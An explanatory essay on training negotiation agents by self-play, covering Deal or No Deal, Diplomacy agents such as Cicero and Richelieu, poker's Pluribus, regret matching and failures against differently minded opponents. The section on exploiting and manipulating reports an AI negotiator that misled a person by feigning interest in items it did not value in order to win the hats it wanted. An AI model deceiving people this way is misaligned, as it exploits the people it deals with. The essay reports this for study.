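# Learning to negotiate by self-play, and why it can fail against opponents with different goals and reasoning strengths

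## Negotiation games and how self-play trains an agent

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program adjusts towards whatever earned it more points, then plays against copies of the adjusted version. This method has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than the best people. In two-player games like these, one player's win is the other's loss. But two firms negotiating a contract both lose if the talks break down, so they share an interest in reaching a deal even though they disagree about its terms. Researchers disagree about how well self-play prepares a program for negotiation, mostly because it will have to deal with people and programs that are not copies of it. These may want different things, follow different norms, or think fewer or more steps ahead.

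*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) uses a bargaining game that other researchers have since taken up. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of item values, which total 10 points for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so no division can give both players their full 10. The players exchange written messages, and then each privately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. If the entries don't match, or the talks end without a deal, both score zero.

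In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a score. Lewis and colleagues first trained one to imitate people, using a collection of 5,808 human negotiations. They then trained it further by trial and error against a frozen copy of the imitator, and had it choose its messages by simulating how the conversation might continue. Against the imitator, the finished agent reached a deal in 94.4 per cent of dialogues and averaged 8.3 points. Against people, it reached a deal in 57.2 per cent and averaged 4.6. The plain imitator had averaged 4.7 against people, so the extra training and planning together did not improve the agent's score with them, although they lowered the humans' average from 5.8 points to 4.2. The transcripts suggest that the agent did worse with people than with the imitator because it tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked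 well on the imitator, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

The partner in this experiment was frozen, though, so it could never learn to refuse. When both sides learn, the result can be quite different. In a simpler bargaining game in *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agents started with low offers and shifted over time towards fair ones, which were more likely to be accepted. By the final round, 53 per cent of one player's offers were even splits, while the remaining 47 per cent still kept nine tenths for the proposer.

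In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) later trained GPT-3.5, then the most capable language model the public could fine-tune, by putting live copies of it on both sides of Deal or No Deal. This improved its results with people, but less than its results with copies of itself. After ten rounds of training, it reached a deal in 96.4 per cent of games with itself and 76.5 per cent of games with people, up from 13.3 per cent with people before training. Some of the remaining gap came from people who did not read its longer messages to the end.

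### Payoffs, equilibria and conventions

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation with a set of players, a set of choices for each player, and a number, called the payoff, that each player receives for each combination of choices. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, and it can include chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five. Machine-learning papers usually call a strategy a policy.

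In one of Lewis and colleagues' dialogues, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The person valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. If the agent takes both hats and the person takes the rest, they score 10 and 6. If they take one hat each and the person takes everything else, they score 5 and 8. Both players score above zero in either deal, but the agent does better in the first and the person in the second. A game like this, in which players gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gain, is called a mixed-motive game.

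In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is a loss for the others. Liao and colleagues turned Deal or No Deal into such a game by changing each player's reward to *X* + λ*Y*, where *X* is the player's own item score, *Y* is the other player's, and λ is a number between −1 and 1. With λ = 0, the game is unchanged. With λ = 1, both players receive the sum of their scores, 16 each in the two-hat deal, and have no reason to compete. With λ = −1, they receive +4 and −4, and hardly anything is left to negotiate because the player who would come out behind does better by refusing the deal.

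A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given set of opponents' strategies. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition as

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy π′ᵢ

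where Vᵢ is player i's expected payoff, π is the full set of strategies, and π₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone except i. Exploitability measures the distance from that condition: it is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response while the other strategies stay as they are. At an equilibrium it is zero.

In the last step of the hats example, each player privately enters a division. If the agent enters the two-hat deal, the person's best response is to enter it too, for 6 points instead of none. If the person enters it, the agent's best response is also to enter it, so the two-hat deal is an equilibrium. By the same argument, so are the one-hat-each deal and every other division of the pool. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't single out one of them, which game theorists call the equilibrium selection problem.

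The problem is harmless in two-player zero-sum games because suitable self-play methods converge to an equilibrium strategy, which in a balanced game does not lose on average to any opponent. In other games, no single strategy does well against everything the other players might do. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies negotiation as an important class of such games.

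People solve the selection problem with conventions. A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if others use it too. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of language. An agent that learned to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not arrive at English, however well the copies understood one another.

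A player also has to infer its opponent's type, which consists of the opponent's hidden goals, norms and depth of reasoning. In Deal or No Deal, a player's type includes its private values and the point at which it would rather get nothing than give in. A player who reasons less deeply considers what others usually do, while a deeper reasoner considers what they will do after they have thought about it in turn. Bakhtin and colleagues used a narrower definition of type that a program can compute with. Their types differ in how closely a player keeps to ordinary human play and how single-mindedly it pursues points. Their agent assumes that everyone knows the mix of types but nobody knows which type a given opponent is.

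### Diplomacy

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and alliance. Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. A power that reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Each year has two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn, and a winter adjustment in which powers build or disband units to match the centres they hold.

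In a movement round, every player writes an order for each unit to hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or (for fleets) convoy an army across water. All players then reveal their orders at once. A player may have up to 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, so one player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn.

Combat depends on support. Suppose a French army in Paris attacks a German army in Burgundy. One against one is a standoff, so neither army moves. If an army in Marseille supports the attack, two beat one and the German army has to retreat or disband. The support order has to name the exact move, such as "Paris to Burgundy", the example used in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019). If the army in Paris moves to Picardy instead, the support has no effect. An attack on Marseille from a third province also cancels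 the support.

The supporting army may belong to another power, and players mostly bargain over this support because a power rarely gets far against its neighbours alone. Each plan of attack is a small convention that works only between partners who share it. Two allies may be equally happy to attack in the north or the south, but they fail if one orders the northern attack and the other supports the southern one.

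In the version of Diplomacy with messages (which players call "press"), players hold private one-to-one conversations before each round of orders. They may promise anything, but their promises are not binding. All orders are revealed at the same time, so a player discovers a broken promise too late to respond that turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, the first agent to reach human level in this version. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

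In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have learned to communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues list some of the signals: an unrequested support order can suggest a move or offer an alliance, and a convoy order towards Switzerland, which no unit may enter, proposes a draw.

Most games end without an outright winner, and researchers then usually apply sum-of-squares scoring. A player with C centres receives C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. If the final counts are 12, 9, 7, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the squares add up to 294. The leader scores 144/294, or about 49 per cent, well above its 35 per cent share of the centres. The others score about 27.6, 16.7, 5.4, 1.4, 0 and 0 per cent. If the leader then takes one centre from the runner-up, its score rises to 56 per cent and the runner-up's falls to 21 per cent. The third player's score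 also falls, from 16.7 to 16.2 per cent, although its centre count hasn't changed.

Diplomacy as a whole is a zero-sum game, because the scores always add up to 100 per cent. But it has seven players, and any two of them can gain together at the expense of the other five. The game is mixed-motive between those two, and the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover Diplomacy.

To compare agents, researchers often seat one agent with six copies of another and report its average score, here called the one-versus-six score. Agents of equal strength would each get 1/7, about 14.3 per cent. A score far below that can mean that the lone agent plays badly, or that it plays well by conventions the other six don't share. Swapping the roles, so that six copies of the first agent play one copy of the second, helps to distinguish these two cases.

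### The self-play loop

Liao and colleagues used about the simplest form of self-play there is, and it shows all the parts:

1. Two copies of the model, identical except for the private values in their instructions, play 500 games of Deal or No Deal.
2. The game's rules score every game. Each game leaves two records, one from each side of the table, which makes 1,000 records with 1,000 scores.
3. The researchers work out the average score, discard every record that did not beat it, and train the model further on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to write what the successful players wrote.
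4. The updated model takes both seats, and the loop starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Step 3 defines success as a better-than-average result against the current copy. If the copy tolerates a sentence that would make a person quit the negotiation, training does not remove it. Because step 4 replaces both players together, the agent may never face an opponent that punishes a habit the copies share. But the opponent also improves exactly as fast as the agent, which is a large part of why self-play works so well in chess.

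Other versions of self-play update the agent differently. Lewis and colleagues raised the probability of the words in dialogues that scored above the running average and lowered it for the rest. DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, computes an approximate equilibrium among a few candidate moves on every turn and trains its networks towards it. It plays against slightly out-of-date copies of itself, which keeps training stable.

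Three other training methods resemble self-play. An agent can train against a fixed opponent, which moves it towards a best response to that one player. Lewis and colleagues used this method, although they called it self-play. They froze the partner because when both partners learned, their messages stopped resembling human English. An agent can also train against a population of different opponents. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* builds on one such method, policy-space response oracles, in which each round trains a new strategy against a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the population. Finally, a model can learn from recorded human games without playing at all. The resulting imitation policy predicts and copies the moves of human players, and it tends to inherit their weaknesses. Lewis and colleagues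 found theirs too willing to compromise.

In practice, people combine self-play with human data. Paquette and colleagues trained their Diplomacy agent on a dataset of more than 150,000 human games, then had it play all seven powers against itself. For a self-driving system, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combined roughly 60 years of simulated self-play with just 30 minutes of recorded human driving, and the recordings noticeably improved the system's coordination with stand-ins for human drivers.

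### Exploiting and manipulating

An agent can avoid losing on average without being able to exploit its opponents, which means gaining from regular weaknesses in how they play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal odds. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock, whom an exploiting agent would beat every time by playing paper.

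A very strong player can also be easy to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 78 per cent of the points after a statistical correction to reduce the role of luck. They then held DORA fixed and trained other agents only to beat it. The best of these won 90.5 per cent of its games against DORA, and 85.8 per cent when DORA searched for extra moves during play. The players exchanged no messages, so verbal deception played no part.

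Manipulation means steering another player's choice by deception or pressure rather than by a better offer or a true reason. The agent did this in the hats dialogue. It cared only about the hats, but it opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, the agent said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. Giving up the books looked like a concession, and the person agreed. The agent had given up only items it didn't value, so it scored its full 10 points. The person got 6 points, so a manipulated player can still do better than with no deal. If each side had taken one hat, the person would have got 8.

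Self-play might teach either skill, both or neither, and what researchers expect depends on how they view the method. Some think self-play is enough. Others think that it prepares an agent only for copies of itself, that it must be tied to human behaviour, or that agents must train against varied opponents. They disagree about whether self-play teaches an agent to exploit weaker or different reasoners, whether it teaches manipulation, and whether the coordination it produces carries over to new partners and new games.

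## The view that self-play is enough

Self-play needs no recordings of people or hand-built opponents, and a simulator can supply as many games as researchers can pay for. Self-play can also find strategies that people have overlooked. The argument that self-play is enough starts with a proof for two-player zero-sum games.

### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose

Suppose Anna and Ben play a two-player zero-sum game and each uses an equilibrium strategy. Anna averages v points, so Ben averages −v. By the definition of an equilibrium, Ben cannot raise his average above −v by switching to another strategy. Their payoffs always add up to zero, so Anna's average cannot fall below v, whatever strategy Ben switches to. Anna therefore does not need to know how he thinks or what he wants.

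In a balanced game, v is zero. If the rules favour one seat, the players can take turns in it so that the advantages cancel out. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call an equilibrium strategy "unbeatable" in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy only breaks even, but in a game as complicated as poker, opponents make mistakes and lose money to it.

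The proof infers Anna's payoff from Ben's, and that inference fails in negotiation. In Deal or No Deal, Ben can walk away, and both players then score zero. He gains nothing by this, so the two strategies can still be an equilibrium, even though Anna loses when he walks away.

Two-player zero-sum games also have no equilibrium selection problem. If Anna learns one equilibrium and Ben learns another, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they play each other. Brown and Sandholm contrast this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

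### Regret matching

One way to find an equilibrium by self-play is regret matching, which the economists Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000 (Neller and Lanctot, 2013, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned in total by choosing that action in every past round. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability.

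Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, give the update rule. After a round in which the opponent plays b, the regret for each action a becomes

R(a) + v(a, b) − v(π, b)

where v(a, b) is the payoff from playing a against b, and v(π, b) is the average payoff from π, the mixture of actions the player was using.

Matching pennies is an example of the rule. Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a point from Anna if they differ.

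In round 1, all regrets are zero, so both players choose at random. Suppose both show heads. Against Ben's heads, Anna would earn 1 with heads and −1 with tails, and her even mixture earns 0 on average. Her regret is now +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Ben's is −1 for heads and +1 for tails.

In round 2, Anna therefore shows heads for certain and Ben shows tails for certain, so Ben wins. Anna earns −1 and would have earned +1 with tails, so her regret for tails rises by 2, to +1, and her regret for heads stays at +1. Ben earns +1 and would have earned −1 with heads, so his regret for heads falls by 2, to −3, and his regret for tails stays at +1.

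In round 3, Anna goes back to even odds while Ben still shows tails for certain. His play will soon push her towards tails, which will then push him towards heads. Their strategies keep cycling, but their averages over all rounds approach even odds, the equilibrium.

If both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Let u be Anna's average payoff over all rounds, and suppose each player's average regret (the largest total regret divided by the number of rounds) is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Anna more than u + ε per round against Ben's past play, so none can earn her more than that against his average strategy. By the same reasoning, no strategy of Ben's can hold Anna's average strategy below u − ε. When both play their average strategies, Anna therefore gets at least u − ε, and she could get at most u + ε by switching,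 so neither player can gain more than 2ε. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2024), a blog post on poker algorithms, states that the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium if both average regrets are below ε.

After two rounds of matching pennies, each player's average regret is ½, so the bound on what either could gain by switching from their average strategy is 1 point per round. Anna's average strategy is to play heads 75 per cent of the time, and Ben's is to play heads 25 per cent of the time. Anna could gain ¾ of a point per round by switching, and Ben could gain ¼. Gray and colleagues note that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long halves the bound.

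Self-play's guarantees depend on the details of the algorithm. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes a case in which players who update in turn both end with zero regret but can still lose heavily to a best response. The paper then repairs the proof for the methods used in poker. Some successful self-play programs have no such proof. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players, who later learned to beat the programs as they gained experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

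Low regret guarantees less when there are more than two players or the payoffs don't add up to a constant. According to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, a set of lecture notes, joint play then approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play that no player could improve on by committing in advance to a single strategy. The pattern may rely on something that coordinates the players, as traffic lights coordinate drivers. In self-play, the copies' shared history can do this, but a stranger does not have that history. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, notes that following even an exact equilibrium has no performance guarantee in a game with more than two players.

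### Six-player poker

Self-play worked in poker with more than two players before anyone could explain why. Gibson (2013) reports in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that counterfactual regret minimisation, which extends regret minimisation to games with many successive decisions, had already produced winning three-player agents. Brown and Sandholm later built Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

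Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play and using no human games. In each training step, one copy reviewed a simulated hand and calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done against the other copies' current strategies. It added these differences to running totals, called regrets, and then chose the actions with the highest totals more often. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

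The resulting strategy was coarse because Pluribus treated similar hands alike and considered only a few bet sizes. During play, it refined the strategy by searching ahead from its current position. The search let each player continue with the trained strategy or with one of three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising, rather than assuming that opponents would keep to a single strategy. Brown and Sandholm chose these variants by hand, so Pluribus had some help from designed opponents, although all four options came from its own strategy.

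In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.) In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These are high win rates for six-player poker, although Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that the best two-player programs had somewhat higher ones.

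Pluribus never adapted to its opponents. The professionals knew each player by a fixed alias, so they could study how Pluribus played from day to day, but its results stayed fairly steady. Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. Professionals regard it as a mistake to open a betting round after only calling in the previous one, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do. An agent trained to copy professionals would have been unlikely to learn to play this way.

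Brown and Sandholm do not claim to explain this success theoretically. They mention two properties that their algorithm has in every finite game: it eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative, and in the long run it does as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Neither property comes close to guaranteeing success against professionals.

MacQueen and Wright (2023) propose a fuller explanation in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. They suggest that poker among good players is close to a collection of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair at the table. In their example, a small card game, a player with a bad card can pay to stay in, and loses if either of two opponents with good cards also stays in. The player's payoff depends on what the two opponents do together, so no collection of two-player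 games can reproduce it. But folding a good card is never an advantage, and if sensible opponents always stay in, the game splits into pairs.

Splitting into pairs is not enough, as another of their examples shows. A player lowers its guard because its two rivals are busy attacking each other. This is an equilibrium, since none of the three can gain by changing alone. But if both rivals turn on the unguarded player, it loses to both. For self-play to be safe, each pair of strategies must also be close to an equilibrium of its own two-player game. MacQueen and Wright prove that if both conditions hold, meeting new opponents can cost a player at most

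(n − 1)γ + 2δ

where n is the number of players, δ is the error from treating the game as a collection of pairs, and γ is the most that anyone could gain by switching strategy within a pair.

They tested this on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. Across 900 self-play training runs, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026. The bound was on average 2.5 times the largest loss they found. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends heavily on conventions, δ and γ were much higher, and strategies from self-play were highly vulnerable to new partners. Texas hold'em is too large to check directly. The Leduc result also covers only opponents that learned by self-play, so using it to explain Pluribus's success against people requires the further assumption that professionals play in the same part of the game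 as those opponents.

If MacQueen and Wright are right, self-play's success in poker is weak evidence that it is enough for Diplomacy. Suppose France attacks Germany with Italian support. The attack's success depends on the combination of Italy's and Germany's orders, so France's payoff is not the sum of one game with Italy and another with Germany. Good play does not remove this dependence, because players need one another's support to make progress. DORA reached superhuman strength through self-play in two-player Diplomacy, where there are no allies.

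### Language models

An agent that learns from scratch has to invent its own conventions, which unfamiliar opponents will not share. A language model has already learned many conventions from human text, so self-play may only have to teach it to use them well. Liao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 partly supports this idea.

Liao and colleagues trained their models with a form of filtered behaviour cloning, keeping only the better-than-average games. They trained one set of models on the original, semi-competitive version of Deal or No Deal and another on a cooperative version, where both players receive the sum of the two scores. The models were given instructions but no example dialogues. To test them with people, the researchers recruited 60 online workers, paid them mostly according to the points they scored, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

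| Version of the game | Score with copies, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Two copies of a model can average at most 7.5 points in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. GPT-4, a stronger model, averaged 4.3 and 8.8 with copies of itself without training, and GPT-3.5 scored well above that after self-play. In the cooperative game, GPT-3.5's score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

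Self-play also did about as well as training on human data. GPT-3.5 trained on 300 human games from Lewis and colleagues' collection averaged 4.8 points with people in the semi-competitive game, compared with 4.9 for self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play on top of the human data raised the score to 5.7, and a third round lowered it to 5.5.

Lewis and colleagues found the opposite when they let both partners learn, as the messages drifted away from English. Liao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to become dependent on its copies. Better language models may also be less easily degraded by self-play. Or, since a language model has learned from the writing of many people, playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied population.

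#### How much was learning the rules

The model's average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, mostly because it reached more deals. Before training, it reached a deal in only 13.3 per cent of its games with people and 6.8 per cent of its games with copies of itself. After training, it reached a deal in 76.5 per cent of its games with people. Dividing the average score with people by the share of those games that ended in a deal gives roughly 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. At 6.0 points per deal, the extra deals alone would have raised the average to about 4.6.

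The deals did not become more efficient either. Liao and colleagues counted how often a game ended in a division where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In games with people, the share of all games that ended this way rose from 8.9 to 49 per cent, but the share of deals that did so was about two thirds both before and after training. When the researchers excluded games without a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and score with people fell from 0.29 to −0.04. They conclude that the model learned to follow the instructions and keep track of the items, but showed little sign of learning negotiation tactics.

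The model learned some very basic things. Before training, it invented items, misstated its own values and entered divisions that contradicted what it had just agreed. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found such inconsistencies in 27 per cent of messages before training and 6 per cent after. Formatting mistakes were a smaller problem in the semi-competitive game, where they occurred in 14 per cent of games but ended only 1 per cent of games.

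The gain still matters, because a negotiator has to record agreements correctly to be of any use. But GPT-4's scores without self-play training suggest that a stronger model already has much of this competence, and so has less to gain from the same training. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its results are weak evidence about whether self-play would teach tactics to a model that can already play the game.

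#### The strictly competitive version

The worst results came from the zero-sum version, where the model reached more agreements with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 per cent of games ended without a deal.

The model had learned to enter the items that the *other* player should receive. When two copies both do this, their entries still match, so the game accepts the deal. Suppose the model agrees to take the hats and leave its partner everything else. The model enters "everything else", and a partner that is a copy enters "hats". A human partner would list their own items, so they would also enter "everything else", and the deal would fail. Self-play had produced a convention that worked only between copies, even though the model had started with a good command of English.

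This result is compatible with the theory. Self-play's guarantee in two-player zero-sum games applies to algorithms that drive regret towards zero, and filtered behaviour cloning is not known to be one of them. So few games produced a positive score that the researchers also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a deal, which rewarded agreement for its own sake. The test is also unusual, because a player who refuses every deal in this version scores zero, which is the most that any player can guarantee. The missing agreements therefore carried no penalty under the rules, but they do show that training against copies can reinforce an accidental habit when useful feedback is scarce.

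### Richelieu

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *Richelieu* that their language-model agent, which plays Diplomacy with messages, outperforms Cicero without training on any human Diplomacy games.

Richelieu uses self-play to build a memory and leaves the language model unchanged. On each turn, the agent assesses who its friends and enemies are, chooses a short-term goal, and searches its memory to see how well similar goals turned out in similar situations. It then negotiates, judging whether the other players are telling the truth, and issues its orders. In self-play, copies of the agent control all seven powers and add their experiences to the memory.

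Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu in games where it played three or four powers and Cicero played the rest. When Richelieu played four powers, each copy of it won 6.8 per cent of games on average, against 6.0 per cent for each copy of Cicero. When it played three, the figures were 6.7 and 6.1 per cent. Most games had no outright winner, and Richelieu was somewhat more likely than Cicero to finish those games in the lead. Richelieu scored about 10 per cent higher than Cicero on a tournament scoring system that rewards finishing in the lead.

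The difference in wins is small enough to be due to chance. In the four-power test, the win rates of the four identical copies of Richelieu ranged from 6.2 to 7.4 per cent, a wider gap than the one between Richelieu and Cicero. Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points on a single copy's win rate. The evidence better supports the view that Richelieu is roughly equal to Cicero than that it is clearly stronger, though even equality would be notable for an agent that uses no human game records.

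Self-play accounts for only part of that strength. When Guan and colleagues added the agent's components one at a time, GPT-4 on its own won 0.4 per cent of games against Cicero, and in 94.6 per cent it lost all its centres or another power won. Adding the reasoning steps and the memory raised its win rate to 5.2 per cent, and self-play raised it to 6.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from a procedure that people designed, and the agent also started with the rules, the map and "domain knowledge". Self-play helped every language model they tried. Llama 3 went from 2.3 percentage points behind Cicero to about level. The gains eventually levelled off for every model, which Guan and colleagues expected because each new game adds less to the memory than the last.

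Every game against Cicero included several copies of Richelieu and no human players. Each copy could therefore negotiate with others that reasoned exactly as it did. A single Richelieu playing with six humans would have had no such partners.

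## The view that self-play prepares an agent only for copies of itself

An agent that learns to negotiate by self-play deals only with players that share its goals, norms and way of reasoning, and on this view it is ready only for such players. Bakhtin and colleagues came close to this view after they extended DORA from two-player Diplomacy to the full seven-player game. DORA did badly there among agents that had learned from human games, and even among copies of a separately trained DORA. They concluded that self-play from scratch may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game.

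### Why the guarantee stops at two players

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games holds because Ben can't hurt Anna without helping himself. If there is a third player, Cleo, Ben can hurt Anna in a way that benefits Cleo and leaves his own payoff unchanged, even if the three payoffs still add up to zero. An equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only the switches that would make Ben better off.

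In an invented game, Anna, Ben and Cleo each name one of the other two. If two players name each other, they win 1 point each and the third loses 2. Otherwise everyone scores zero. Suppose that in one training run, the copies in Anna's and Ben's seats learn to name each other. This is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching and Cleo can't break up the pair on her own. In a second run, the copies in Ben's and Cleo's seats pair up instead. If Anna from the first run then plays with Ben and Cleo from the second, she names Ben, but Ben and Cleo name each other. Anna loses 2 points with a strategy that won her 1 point per game in training. All three players are using equilibrium strategies, but Anna's comes from a different equilibrium than Ben's and Cleo's.

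The same thing can happen with only two players when they can gain together. In another invented example, France plans to attack Germany with Italian support, either in the north or in the south. France and Italy each score 1 point if they choose the same plan and 0 if they don't. At first, both copies choose at random. If Italy chooses north slightly more often, north becomes France's best response, which in turn makes north better for Italy. The copies end up choosing north every time, and each scores 1. In another run, they may settle on south by the same process and score the same.

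If each run is equally likely to settle on either plan, two independent runs have an even chance of matching, so the average score across pairs is 0.5. Any given pair scores either 1 every time or 0 every time, and neither run's training record shows which. With ten equally good plans, the average would fall to 0.1.

France could protect itself by choosing between the two plans at random, which earns 0.5 on average whatever Italy does. In rock-paper-scissors, the random strategy is safe against strangers and is also what self-play converges to. In the support game, the safe strategy earns half as much as the copies can earn together, so training moves the agent away from it.

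MacQueen and Wright, who use the same matching game as an illustration, call the possible loss a strategy's vulnerability:

Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ(s) is player i's payoff when everyone uses the strategies they learned together, and the second term is the lowest payoff player i can get with the same strategy when the others may play differently. In the support game, an agent that always chooses north has a vulnerability of 1, its entire payoff in training.

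Copies can also come to depend on their shared history. Suppose that France and Italy learn to alternate, choosing north in one game and south in the next, so that they match every time. If each agent keeps only the overall frequencies, half north and half south, and not which direction comes next, they match only half the time, even though both come from the same run.

### When the other player wants something else

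Two agents that know different plans could solve their problem by agreeing on one in advance, but that would not help if they disagreed about what counts as an acceptable deal.

In a third invented example, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. In self-play, the responder is a copy of the proposer that cares only about its own points. It accepts an offer of 1 because 1 is better than nothing, so the proposer learns to keep 9.

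Suppose that 60 per cent of real opponents refuse any offer below 4. Some may think a low offer is unfair, while others may reason further ahead and refuse in the hope of a better offer next time. The remaining 40 per cent accept an offer of 1, as the copies do.

| Proposer's strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Offer 1 to everyone | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Offer 4 to everyone | 6 |
| Offer 4 to those who would refuse less, and 1 to the rest | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 |

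The self-play agent expects 9 points and gets 3.6. It would earn more by offering 4 to everyone whenever more than a third of its opponents refuse low offers. But an offer of 4 earns only 6 points from a copy that would have accepted 1, so training discourages that offer. To reach 7.2, the agent would also have to tell the two types of opponent apart, perhaps from what they say before the offer. Self-play gives it no practice at this, because all its opponents are the same type.

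Self-play need not produce such a greedy proposer. If the copies learned to refuse anything below 4, offering 4 would be the best response, and this would also be an equilibrium. In the multi-issue bargaining experiments, self-play moved about half of one player's offers to even splits. An agent that learned to offer 4 would earn 6 points from real opponents, much better than 3.6. It would still miss the extra 1.2 points it could earn by recognising opponents who would accept less.

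### Different norms of fairness

Responders who refuse low offers may be following a norm of fairness, and two fair-minded players can follow different norms. Suppose one deal pays two players 9 and 3 points, and another pays them 5 each. A player who wants the largest total prefers the first deal, by 12 points to 10. A player who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible prefers the second, by 5 points to 3. Both norms are impartial, since neither depends on which player is which. If each player holds out for the deal it prefers under its own norm, both may end up with nothing.

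Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how separately trained agents bargain with each other. They had in mind companies that each train a system to negotiate for them without first agreeing on what it should treat as fair.

They compared two kinds of game. In the first kind, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, players are tempted to cheat, but only one outcome clearly counts as cooperation. The second kind had several cooperative outcomes that favoured different players. In one of these games, the players scored only if they chose the same option, but they preferred different options. In the other, two players moved around a grid. They could collect one coin only by stepping on it together, which benefited one player more than the other. A second coin was available only to the player of the same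 colour. Always taking the shared coin produced the highest total score, while making the scores more equal meant sometimes letting the less favoured player take its own coin.

Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat, learning one policy that maximised a chosen measure of fairness and another that punished partners who departed from it. Others used a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what the other player learns. To avoid favouring one norm, Stastny and colleagues gave the maximum score to any outcome that was best under at least one of the norms in that experiment.

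In the first kind of game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same norm and sharply between agents with different norms. In the bargaining game with coins, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

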